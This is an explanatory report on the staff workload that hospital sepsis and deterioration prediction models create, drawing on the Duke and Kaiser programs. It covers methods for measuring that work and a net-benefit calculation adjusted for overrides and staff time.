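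Interviews reveal some of the work that records miss. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. To limit interruptions, the nurses often grouped patients from one area of the department into a single call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. One mentioned something from the chart to show that this was not a "cold call".

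A nurse might have to wait an hour or two to speak to a physician who was resuscitating another patient. Nurses also sometimes delayed a call because the chart contained too little information for them to feel confident. The model could therefore flag a patient long before the physician knew, and a study that timed only the software would overstate how early the warning reached the physician.

The calls also reversed the usual chain of command. Hao (2020), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, quotes a nurse's first reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" Some physicians feared being sued if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. In Sandhu and colleagues' study, one nurse reported never arguing with a physician who was not worried, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen.

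Physicians sometimes wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient, but the nurses could not tell them. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, recalls having no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". The nurses had to defend the model's predictions over the phone, although neither they nor the physicians could inspect how it had made them.

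Hao reports that the nurses settled on one call a day covering several patients. That is hard to reconcile with a four-hour forecast and 21 patients a day, and the interviews suggest that the nurses instead grouped calls when they could.

Physicians said they were less likely to ignore a person than a pop-up, but the calls interrupted them, and afterwards they had to find the resident and nurse treating the patient. One complained that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later, even though a physician who orders them has obviously already thought of infection. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whose physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, so some of the nurses' earlier calls had evidently been unnecessary.

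Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop the program, and several of the researchers were named inventors of the model, which Duke had licensed to a company. Both facts would tend to make the account more favorable to the program, so they give little reason to doubt the complaints.

Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this kind of effort "repair work". They argue that a new AI system disrupts working relationships, which somebody has to repair before the system can function. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this work, including the emotional labor of tactfully presenting a score to a doctor. Walker (2024) adds that organizations often fail to plan for such work, which helps explain why it is missing from budgets.

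The calls may have done more good than the predictions. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the report, Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the nurses kept reminding physicians about sepsis. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about being more vigilant because a call might come. If reminders account for much of the benefit, a hospital that bought the model without paying for the nurses would miss much of that benefit. Duke chose to evaluate the program by comparing periods before and after its introduction, which cannot separate the model's effect from that of the calls.

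### Replies, explanations and upkeep

A clinician who already knows that a patient is very ill may still have to check the data behind the score, acknowledge the alert and record in the software that they agree. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls this "verification work". In some hospitals it can happen dozens of times a shift.

Explaining an override can take longer than accepting the advice, especially where managers monitor override rates. This gives busy clinicians a reason to comply that is unrelated to the patient. In the decision rule described earlier, the paperwork acts as a penalty for not treating, which lowers the threshold for treatment. Requiring explanations may therefore raise acceptance even though clinicians trust the model no more than before.

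Maintenance begins well before launch. Sendak and colleagues estimate that staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, the equivalent of roughly four people working full time for a year. The estimate excludes the many graduate students, medical students and clinical fellows who helped. In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between departments. Hao reports that head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over.

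Much of the work continued afterwards, as the team sent out weekly reports, monitored the model's inputs and revised the software. The nurses used a standard paper template alongside the tablet, and the second version of the software was not meant to replace that template. Measuring the nurses' work from the app alone would therefore leave out what they did on paper.

Hospitals also keep changing in ways that affect the data. Reinmund and colleagues describe a deterioration model whose inputs became inconsistent when the hospital adopted a heart-damage blood test with a different sensitivity. Somebody has to notice the change, work out how it affects the predictions and correct the model. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* (2025), regard breakdown and repair as a permanent feature of digital systems, so a budget that ends at launch is likely to be too small.

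### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, assigned dedicated staff to screen alerts from its Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and it issues an alert when that risk reaches 8%. Escobar and colleagues (2020) report in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* that this threshold produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations.

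Ward clinicians could see the scores in the pilot at two hospitals, but Kaiser removed them from the wards' screens for the wider rollout (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). A nurse working remotely now reads the chart first and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and consults the physician. The remote nurse later checks the chart again to make sure somebody responded. Up to 12 hours' warning usually leaves time for these steps.

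According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), remote nurses watch the alerts day and night, and Kaiser decided that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time equivalents to keep a rapid response nurse available at all hours. At 40 hours a week each, these posts provide 168 hours, exactly enough for one nurse at all times before any allowance for leave. Rapid response nurses must document their assessment within three hours of an alert, using a standard phrase, and have done so more than 90% of the time.

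Paulson and colleagues reported about 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day per hospital. The rapid response nurses have no regular patients, so they can respond to an alert without leaving anyone else uncovered. At other times, they visit high-risk patients. At Duke, by contrast, one nurse had about 21 emergency patients a day to review on top of existing duties.

Escobar and colleagues studied the rollout at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They compared patients who set off an alert at hospitals running the program with patients who would have set one off at hospitals not running it.

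| | Program running | Not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations that reached the alert threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay, survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the program avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients, or 520 a year. Applying that rate to the 153,000 annual hospitalizations they cite gives a lower total of about 460.

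The cause of the improvement is less clear. Kaiser did not randomize patients, and it chose most hospitals' place in the rollout for practical reasons. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in the treatments patients received. They could not establish exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. The nurses' notes show that somebody responded, but the program, though well documented, has no clear record of which part of the response helped.

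The nurses' cost is also missing from the results, which cover deaths, intensive care and length of stay. AHRQ reports who paid (a foundation supported the pilot and Kaiser funded the rest) but not how much. At 4.2 full-time posts per hospital, the 19 hospitals would need about 80 rapid response nurses, plus the remote team. That could be excellent value if the program prevents several hundred deaths a year, but calculating the extra cost would require knowing how many of those nurses Kaiser already employed. Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals may be unable to copy the approach, because Kaiser spreads the remote team's cost across 21 hospitals.

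### How work moves between staff groups

At both Duke and Kaiser, nurses took on screening so that other clinicians would receive fewer unhelpful alerts. This screening can take nurses much more time than it saves the other clinicians. Suppose a model flags 21 patients in a day. A nurse reads all 21 charts and avoids seven calls about patients whose treatment has already started.

| Task | Alerts go straight to physicians | A nurse checks first |
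|---|---|---|
| Nurse reads charts | 0 | 21 × 10 = 210 minutes |
| Nurse telephones physicians | 0 | 14 × 5 = 70 minutes |
| Physicians deal with alerts or calls | 21 × 4 = 84 minutes | 14 × 3 = 42 minutes |
| Total | 84 minutes | 322 minutes |

The total workload has nearly quadrupled, although a survey of the physicians would find that the nurse had halved theirs. The arrangement may still be worthwhile if it protects physicians from interruptions at dangerous moments, or if patients get treatment they would otherwise have missed. But the hospital has to find almost five hours of nursing time, and it loses whatever the nurse would otherwise have done in those hours.

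One of the Duke nurses said they preferred monitoring Sepsis Watch to turning and lifting patients on the unit. Unless the unit needed less lifting, a colleague probably had to do more of it, and a study of the sepsis program would not include that colleague.

Work can also shift to people who have no time for it. Reinmund and colleagues cite a tool that generated medical histories for clinicians, who rarely received them because nurses were too overworked to print and deliver them. A clinician who never received a history might appear in the data as someone who declined to use it.

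Other patients may be worse off if an alert draws staff away from them. Escobar and colleagues checked for this among patients who never reached the alert threshold. Their risk of death did not change significantly, but their adjusted rate of hospital discharge was about 2% lower than before. A difference this small could have many causes, and the check would miss anything that affected neither deaths nor length of stay, such as a delayed wash or a shorter conversation with a worried relative.

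### Recent evidence on workload

Modi argues that many hospitals have added AI tools without removing any existing tasks. In a study by McDonald and colleagues that Modi cites, clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. A better model may therefore not relieve staff if the hospital uses it to issue more alerts. The study found only an association, and units with more alerts may be exhausting for other reasons, such as sicker patients.

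Modi also cites research in which AI tools reduced the time clinicians spent on each note, but clinicians reported more mental fatigue from monitoring the software. Modi's essay covers tools for imaging and documentation as well as forecasting, so its findings may not all apply to a sepsis model. Modi acknowledges evaluations in which AI-supported triage improved patient flow and the early detection of deterioration.

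Nurses interviewed about wearable monitors in *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* (2026) were more positive. They said the system let them follow trends in vital signs away from the bedside and decide from the nurses' station whom to see first. They found it especially useful for patients recovering from surgery or coming off oxygen. Wearable monitors mainly report a patient's present condition, but a forecast could help nurses in the same way if it guided their visits without requiring them to respond to every score.

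These accounts describe how the work felt to staff or what one group did. To find out whether a model saves work overall, researchers would have to time the tasks of every group it affects.

### Only the difference counts

It would be unfair to charge a model for all the work in the table at the start of this section. Nurses took vital signs long before hospitals had prediction software, and emergency physicians have always looked for sepsis. The relevant quantity is

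extra work = work with the model − work without it

and it can be negative. A nurse who spends ten minutes checking an alert has done no extra work if the old routine required the same check an hour later.

Some extra work is also what the system is meant to produce. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied software that sent abnormal vital signs directly to a rapid response team in a British hospital. The software made no forecasts, but it created the same kind of work as models that do. Notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways.

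At the earlier rate, the second group would have produced about 428 notifications, so about 96 of the 524 were additional. Deaths fell from 173 to 147, about 36 fewer than the earlier rate would imply. A before-and-after study cannot prove that the software prevented those deaths.

A better model can also replace one that makes more work for staff. In *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a new score for patients with lung disease in Nottingham, England. It used observations that nurses were already recording electronically, so it required no new data entry. At thresholds where both scores caught about the same share of patients who died or went to intensive care within a day, the standard British warning score gave a false alarm on 16.5% of sets of observations and the new score on 11.1%.

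The new score produces 54 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 sets of observations. If each false alarm takes a nurse five minutes, that saves 4.5 hours per 1,000 sets. To develop a second version of the score, two doctors read the notes of 1,100 hospital stays to identify deteriorations. At 20 minutes a stay, they would have spent about 367 hours. With both of these invented times, it would take about 81,500 sets of observations for the nurses to save as many hours as the doctors spent. That is less than six months' worth at the volume Gonem and colleagues analyzed for 2020.

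The score was tested only on past records, so nobody has shown that nurses would get those hours back. The saving would disappear if the hospital kept running the old score alongside the new one, or lowered the threshold until there were as many alarms as before.

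## How the missing work can be measured

The examples above use invented times for a chart check, a phone call and a false alarm, because hospitals rarely measure them. Six methods could supply real figures or at least show that the work exists. Each misses something, so a hospital would normally need more than one.

| Method | What it records | How to get minutes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
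| Audit log | Each action in the health record, with its time and user | Add up the gaps between actions, up to a cut-off | Anything away from the screen |
| Direct observation | When each task starts and ends | Subtract start from end | Rare events and shifts with no observer |
| Random work sampling | What a person is doing at random moments | Multiply the share of moments by the length of the shift | Short or rare tasks, unless there are many samples |
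| Phone and pager records | Time and length of each call, time of each page and reply | Add up the lengths of the calls | What people discussed, and all talk in person |
| Staff diary | What staff write about their own tasks | Add up the times they report | Whatever they forget or do not regard as work |
| Workload questionnaire | Ratings of effort, time pressure and frustration | None: it gives a score | How long anything took |

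### Timing an alert from the audit log

How long a pop-up stays on the screen is the easiest thing to time. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke's hospitals and clinics in 2015 and 2016, most of them reminders about missing data or forgotten tasks. It left out any that stayed open for more than ten minutes, since the clinician might have gone to do something else. The median was 2.4 seconds for hospital inpatients and 3.6 seconds in clinics.

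Multiplying the median by the number of inpatient pop-ups gives about 35 hours of staff time a month. The true total was higher, at 59 hours, because some pop-ups stayed open much longer than most. A hospital that wants a total should therefore use the mean, which was about four seconds.

Even the mean covers only the time spent on the pop-up itself. A primary care doctor quoted in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011) estimated two to three minutes per alert and 60 to 70 alerts a day, which comes to 2 to 3.5 hours a day. The alerts included test results and many other notifications, and the doctor seems to have counted the work of dealing with them. Most of the work created by a sepsis alert probably also comes after the pop-up closes.

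To include the time spent reading the chart, an analyst can work through the log as follows:

1. Choose an alert and a clinician who received it.
2. Take that clinician's entries in the patient's chart from the alert until the reply, or for a fixed period such as 30 minutes if there is no reply.
3. Put the entries in order and calculate the gap between each one and the next.
4. Choose an idle cut-off, the longest gap that counts entirely as work.
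5. Add up the gaps, repeat this for everyone else who handled the alert, and take the mean over many alerts.
6. Subtract the time that staff would have spent in the chart without the alert.

The choice of cut-off can change the answer enormously. In this invented example, a doctor takes 15 minutes to deal with one alert.

| Time | Entry in the log | What the doctor does next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
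| 02:00:00 | Opens the alert | Reads it | 20 seconds |
| 02:00:20 | Opens the blood results | Reads them | 40 seconds |
| 02:01:00 | Opens the latest note | Reads it | 3 minutes |
| 02:04:00 | Opens the drug list | Glances at it, then examines the patient | 11 minutes |
| 02:15:00 | Answers the alert | | |

When a gap is longer than the cut-off, some analysts count it up to the cut-off, and others could leave it out entirely.

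| Idle cut-off | Long gaps counted up to the cut-off | Long gaps left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 0 |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The doctor spent about four minutes at the screen and 11 with the patient. Leaving out gaps of more than five minutes happens to give the right screen time. A 15-minute cut-off gives the right total, but it would have given the same total if the doctor had spent those 11 minutes on a break.

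*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies and found inactivity cut-offs ranging from five seconds to five minutes. Only eight of the studies reported checking their measures against another source. The five-second cut-off is Epic's own and applies to gaps between clicks or keystrokes, which are much more frequent than audit log entries. This may be why *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data* (Magon, Helkey and colleagues, 2023) needed cut-offs of 90 to 360 seconds to reproduce Epic's figures from raw log entries.

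The most useful check compared the log with recordings of clinicians' screens. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) examined 91 days of record use by 31 clinicians at a children's hospital in California. The log measured login time accurately, with a median of 61 minutes a day against 63 on the recordings. But it greatly underestimated active use, giving a median of 10 minutes a day with a one-minute cut-off, against 47 on the recordings.

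The 47 minutes is probably too high, because the researchers counted a pause as inactive only if it ended in an automatic logout, which took between five and 15 minutes. The true figure may well lie between the two. The times from the log and the recordings still tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.72), so a log can help compare busy days with quiet ones even when its minute counts are wrong.

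Timing a single short task is even harder. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with an observer's times in 101 clinic visits. For physician login, the average difference was 0.2 minutes, but the standard deviation was 1.5 minutes. Errors of that size mostly cancel out over hundreds of visits, but they could make the measured length of a single two-minute chart check unreliable.

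The subtraction in step 6 needs data from before the launch. If the model first runs silently, the analyst can measure how long staff spend in the chart after alerts that nobody saw. If they spend six minutes there in the half hour after a silent alert and nine after a live one, the alert has added three minutes of screen work.

When an alert repeats, adding up the time clinicians spend on it for each patient avoids mistaking several short interruptions for a saving. According to *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, postponing a pop-up saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because the pop-up came back.

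### Why a bedside check leaves no entry

The log gains an entry only when somebody displays or changes data in the record, so no cut-off can recover work that never reached it. A nurse who looks at a patient, feels their skin and asks how they are creates no entry. If the nurse later types in a pulse, the log shows when they typed it but not how long the visit took. Conversations in the corridor are also missing from the log, as are phone calls, which go through a different system.

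A nurse's check is probably less likely to leave a record after a false alert than after a true one. When a check reveals sepsis, the orders and treatments that follow at least show that something happened, but when the patient looks well, the nurse may have nothing to enter. Since most sepsis alerts are false, a hospital that relies on its log could miss most of the checks.

### Watching people work

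An observer with a stopwatch can time these visits. In *How long do nursing staff take to measure and record patients’ vital signs*, Dall'Ora, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) used this method on 16 wards in four English hospitals to time one set of vital signs, a common check after an alert. Earlier estimates had ignored interruptions and the time nurses need to prepare equipment. A hospital should decide how to count both before the observer starts.

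Observers can be fairly consistent if they have clear definitions of tasks. In a study of hospital nurses by Westbrook and colleagues (2009), agreement between observers stayed above 85%, and only 1% of tasks did not fit the researchers' categories. Nurses spent 11.8% of their time multitasking. If a nurse discusses an alert while preparing a drug, counting the full time for both tasks would make the shift look longer than it was.

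The main drawback of direct observation is its cost. *Pragmatic considerations and approaches for measuring staff time as an implementation cost* describes it as the most rigorous method but warns that observers of rare events spend much of their time waiting. At Kaiser's rate of about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, an observer on a single ward could easily see none in a shift.

Random work sampling is cheaper because nobody has to time a whole task. At random moments, an observer notes what each person is doing, or a device prompts the person to record it. The calculation is

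minutes on a task = share of samples × minutes in the shift

Suppose nurses are dealing with alerts in 30 of 1,000 samples, or 3%. In a 12-hour shift, that is about 22 minutes. The standard error of a share p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 14 to 29 minutes. The true range would be wider, because samples from the same nurse on the same night tend to be alike. With only 100 samples, the estimate would be hard to distinguish from zero.

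Results also depend on who records the samples. In *A comparison of self-reported and observational work sampling techniques* (Ampt, Westbrook and colleagues, 2007), nine nurses at an Australian hospital first recorded their own activity, and observers later did the recording.

| Activity | Nurses' own records (667 samples) | Observers (3,243 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 33% | 40% |
| Documentation | 19% | 8% |
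| Ward-related activities | 3% | 7% |

Over an eight-hour shift, documentation would take 91 minutes by the nurses' records and 38 by the observers'. The nurses may have found it easier to answer a prompt when they were already writing. The two periods were also weeks apart, so the work could have changed. Ampt and colleagues concluded that self-recording was unreliable, and the nurses disliked it and preferred being observed.

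Observers are less practical for some staff who handle alerts. *Mapping nurses’ activities in surgical hospital wards* notes that self-reporting can work better for people who cover long distances or whose work is mostly thinking. Both descriptions could fit a rapid response nurse, who walks all over the hospital between periods of reading charts.

Sampling can also miss work that staff leave until the end of a shift. *How do we use the time?* gives this as a reason for observing whole shifts. Some of that work continues after the observer has gone home, so *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026) had observers time emergency physicians during their shifts, then used the event log to measure record use for up to 48 hours afterwards.

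### Calls, diaries and questionnaires

Phone records can show some of the work that the chart leaves out. They show when a call started, how long it lasted and which phones it connected, but not why anyone made it. The nurses at Duke often discussed several patients in one call, so an analyst would have to ask them how many patients each call covered before calculating the minutes per alert. Records of failed calls are also useful, because dialing and redialing take time even if nobody answers.

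Pager records are harder to convert into minutes of work. The time between a page and its reply is mostly waiting, during which the sender can do something else. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* measured how long 12 intensive care clinicians took to acknowledge sepsis alerts on a screen or by text page. These times measure how fast a message gets through, but a clinician who replies in ten seconds may still spend half an hour with the patient. There seems to be little research that checks phone or pager records against the time staff spend on alerts.

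A diary can cover work that no machine records, provided staff complete it soon afterwards. *Pragmatic considerations* rates recall over one week as more rigorous than recall over one to three months. Rough estimates vary widely. In *Evaluating Nurses’ Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), nurses estimated that documentation took between 10% and 50% of a shift, or 72 minutes to six hours of a 12-hour shift. The software vendor's data showed an average of 31%, or 3.7 hours, in flowsheets, the forms for measurements and assessments. Some of the variation may be real, since nurses have different patients.

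*Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management*, a review, describes a more direct test with 79 nurses in Pittsburgh. Observers' timings of record use agreed with the software's time stamps, but the nurses' own estimates did not. People may be better at ranking tasks by time taken than at estimating how long each one takes. When Westbrook and colleagues surveyed 27 nurses, the nurses' ranking correlated significantly with the observed times. A hospital could therefore ask staff which new tasks a model has created, then measure the time those tasks take another way.

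Workload questionnaires measure how demanding the work feels. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. The short version averages the six ratings, so a nurse who gives 70, 10, 80, 60, 75 and 35 scores 55. In the original version, the person also compares the six factors in 15 pairs, and the ratings for the factors they consider more important get more weight.

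A rise in the score from 45 to 55 after a launch would mean that the work felt harder, but the score can't be converted to minutes, and a staff shortage could cause the same rise. Questionnaires are still worth using because a quick task can be exhausting. The typical clinician in the Duke study spent less than a minute a month on inpatient pop-ups, so Elias and colleagues suspect that alert fatigue comes more from the interruptions than from the time they take.

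### Estimating a ward's workload from routine data

Measuring workload takes staff time. Many English hospitals use the Safer Nursing Care Tool, in which a nurse assigns every patient on the ward to a level of need, up to three times a day. Each level corresponds to a number of full-time posts, and the total gives the staffing the ward needs. *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) reports from unpublished observations that the assessments can take a senior nurse up to 30 minutes a day on a 30-bed ward, plus data entry. That is about 20 seconds per assessment. A more detailed tool took one nurse five minutes per patient.

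Meredith and colleagues tested whether a model could estimate the result without anyone asking the nurses. They used 48,493 ward assessments from one English hospital between February 2017 and February 2020. The model's inputs included patients' ages, diagnoses, transfers between wards and first early warning score after admission. They trained the model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

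In the test, patients needed an average of 1.64 posts each, and the model's average error was 0.078 posts per patient, or 4.9%. On a ward of 20 patients, that is about 1.6 posts out of 33. For 95% of assessments, the error was within 0.21 posts per patient, or 4.2 posts on the same ward. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes more than four full-time posts, so even an error of 4.2 posts amounts to no more than about one nurse at any moment.

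This is impressive for such simple inputs, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers removed two wards where more than a third of the predictions fell outside the expected range. They also split the assessments at random, so the training data included the same wards and probably many of the same patients. The model tended to underestimate the heaviest workloads, where a shortage of nurses matters most. Another hospital might get worse results, and a live version would need diagnoses that many hospitals enter only later.

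Nurses' assessments are also an imperfect standard. Meredith and colleagues suspect that some nurses may have overstated patients' needs to get more staff. They argue that an automated system would be objective and reduce this bias, but a model trained on inflated ratings will also inflate its estimates, even if its users don't intend it to.

The model's more basic limitation for measuring the burden of alerts is that its inputs describe only the patients. Its estimate would stay the same if a hospital introduced software that took every nurse an extra hour. It could still help check whether a ward became busier simply because its patients needed more care.

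### Where simple counts mislead

Hospitals often resort to proxy measures that are easy to count and should rise and fall with workload, most obviously the number of alerts per day. In the earlier example, having a nurse check the alerts first nearly quadrupled staff time without changing the number of alerts, so the count is a poor measure of workload unless the process stays the same.

A hospital that looked only at the typical clinician's alert count would also miss those who receive the most alerts, who are the most likely to complain. The median clinician at Duke saw 12 pop-ups a month, but the busiest 5% saw 41% of all pop-ups. Clinicians in that group averaged 169 a month and spent 13 minutes on them.

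Another proxy is the number of patients staff evaluate for each true case, which is one divided by the positive predictive value. For the imaginary ward, it is three. The number depends heavily on what counts as an evaluation. For the new version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues' results per visit imply about four to eight patients per true case, but they counted 21 to 35 single alerts per case at the same hospitals.

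The ratio can also improve while the workload grows. Suppose an old model raises 80 alerts and finds 20 true cases, and its replacement raises 120 and finds 40. The number of patients evaluated per true case falls from four to three, but staff have 50% more patients to check. That may be worthwhile, since they find twice as many cases, but the hospital still has to provide the extra staff time.

Some researchers estimate workload from activity in electronic health record logs. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* (2026) matched nurses' log entries to the times they clocked in and out. It used the number of charts a nurse opened as a proxy for patient load and switches between patients as a proxy for mental effort. A model that sends nurses to more charts would raise both figures, but a nurse who spends an hour with one very sick patient could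 have low figures even if the shift was very hard.

### A minimal measurement plan

A hospital does not have to time everything. Four steps would be enough for a reasonable estimate of the work an alert adds.

Hospitals should measure a baseline before launch by running the model silently for several weeks and measuring how staff already deal with the patients it would flag. They should continue measuring for at least three months after launch. At Duke, doctors' median time on a new alert about high blood pressure fell from ten seconds in the first two months to six in the third, then stayed there.

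**Include a comparison group.** Wards that are due to receive the alert later are a natural choice. The estimate is then

extra minutes = change on wards with the alert − change on wards without it

If work on these patients rises from 40 to 55 minutes per nurse per shift on the wards with the alert, and from 42 to 47 on the others, the alert has added about ten minutes. A before-and-after comparison of the alert wards alone would have given 15. Na and colleagues compared lengths of stay in the same way. The assumption behind the method is more plausible if the hospital randomly chooses which wards get the alert first.

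The measurement should cover every group of staff the alert affects. Work sampling suits this because it can reveal tasks that move from one group to another. Ready-made reports from software vendors are a poor substitute. In Rule and colleagues' review, all the studies that relied solely on vendors' measures covered only physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, leaving out bedside nurses. Analysts and trainers can keep a weekly diary, since much of their work takes place in meetings.

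An observer could receive a copy of each alert in a sample, follow it from start to finish, and time everyone who deals with it, including those who only answer a phone. The sample should be random and include nights, weekends and alerts that get no reply. If the time per alert has a standard deviation of ten minutes, 100 alerts would give an average accurate to within about two minutes.

The hospital can also use the sample to correct the audit log. Suppose the observed alerts take an average of 12 minutes of staff time, but the log records only three. For 2,000 alerts a year, the logged time would total 100 hours, and multiplying it by four gives a better estimate of 400. Staff would have spent some of those hours on the same patients anyway, so the hospital should use the comparison group to estimate how many are extra before weighing them against the model's benefits. It would also need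 a new sample whenever it changed the threshold or the people who receive the alerts, because either change could affect how much of the work happens away from the screen.

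## Net benefit once overrides and staff time are counted

Once a hospital knows how many hours its alerts take, it has to weigh those hours against the patients the alerts help. Net benefit can put both on one scale. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues, in *Hypothesis*, call it the most widely used measure of how useful a medical prediction model is in practice. But the usual calculation counts every alert as acted on and as taking no staff time.

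### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a doctor treats patients whose chance of having a condition is at least p, and leaves the others alone. For a patient whose chance is exactly p, the doctor has no preference, so the expected gain from treating must equal the expected loss. If b is the benefit of treating someone who has the condition and h is the harm of treating someone who does not, then

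p × b = (1 − p) × h

Rearranging gives h/b = p/(1 − p). The odds at the threshold are therefore the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

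Net benefit counts each true positive (TP) as one point, subtracts that fraction of a point for each false positive (FP), and divides by the number of patients, N:

NB = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

On the imaginary ward of 1,000 patients, the model raises 40 true alerts and 80 false ones. If p is 10%, each false alert cancels a ninth of a true one. The net benefit is 0.040 − 0.080/9, or 0.0311, which is equivalent to finding 31 real cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts.

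The choice of p is a judgement about values. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to treat to find one real case. An answer of ten means a p of 10%. Since doctors and patients differ, researchers usually calculate net benefit for a range of values and plot the results as a "decision curve". For the ward's 120 alerts, part of that curve is:

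| p | Use the model | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0358 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0311 | −0.0556 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.0200 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| 33% | 0 | −0.4250 | 0 |

The model stops being useful when p reaches one in three, the model's positive predictive value. A hospital with a p that high would want to raise the alert threshold and treat fewer patients.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg acknowledge that the net benefit calculation assumes doctors and patients act in line with their chosen threshold. They note that practice may be messier, and that studies of how a model changes decisions and outcomes can complement the calculation.

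### Subtracting the harm of testing

Decision curve analysis, the standard method, has an optional deduction for the burden of obtaining a prediction. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019) notes that a straightforward analysis ignores the "time and trouble" of collecting data and putting a model into use. To include this burden, the analyst asks how many patients a doctor would test to find one real case if the test were perfect. The analyst then divides one by that number to get the test harm and subtracts it from the net benefit.

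The 2016 paper gives the example of a hypothetical prostate cancer model that requires an MRI scan. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one serious cancer, the test harm is 1/30, or 0.033. A deduction of that size would exceed the ward model's net benefit of 0.0311.

Test harm suits the work of entering data for a model, because staff do this for every patient. Suppose nurses spend 90 seconds per patient entering an extra rating, and the hospital considers one true positive worth five hours of staff time. The hospital would then accept up to 200 ratings for each true positive, so the test harm is 1/200, or 0.005. Work on alerts needs a different term because it arises only for patients who trigger an alert.

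### A formula with overrides and alert work

The following extension is an illustration built here, not an established measure:

NB = (TP/N) × a × k − (FP/N) × f × p/(1 − p) − (alerts/N) × m/V

Here a is the share of true alerts that staff act on, f is the share of false alerts they act on, and k is the share of true alerts without which staff would not have treated the patient in time. Each alert takes m minutes of staff time, and V is the number of staff minutes that the hospital considers worth as much as one true positive.

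The table adds one assumption at a time, with p at 10%. All the inputs are invented.

| Assumption added | True positives per 1,000 patients, after deductions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff act on every alert | 40 − 80/9 | 0.0311 |
| Staff act on 70% of true alerts and 30% of false ones | 28 − 24/9 | 0.0253 |
| Each alert takes 15 minutes, and one true positive is worth five staff hours | 28 − 24/9 − 6 | 0.0193 |
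| Only 40% of true alerts are news | 11.2 − 24/9 − 6 | 0.0025 |

The deduction of 6 is for the staff time spent on 120 alerts. At 15 minutes each, they take 30 hours, which is equivalent to six true positives. In the last row, the model retains only about 8% of its original net benefit. The net benefit would fall to zero if each alert took about 21 minutes.

The share of alerts that identify sick patients staff had not already recognized affects net benefit more than overrides and staff time combined. The standard method does not account for this because it compares the model with treating everyone or no one. In practice, the alternative is usually staff who already recognize many of the sick patients.

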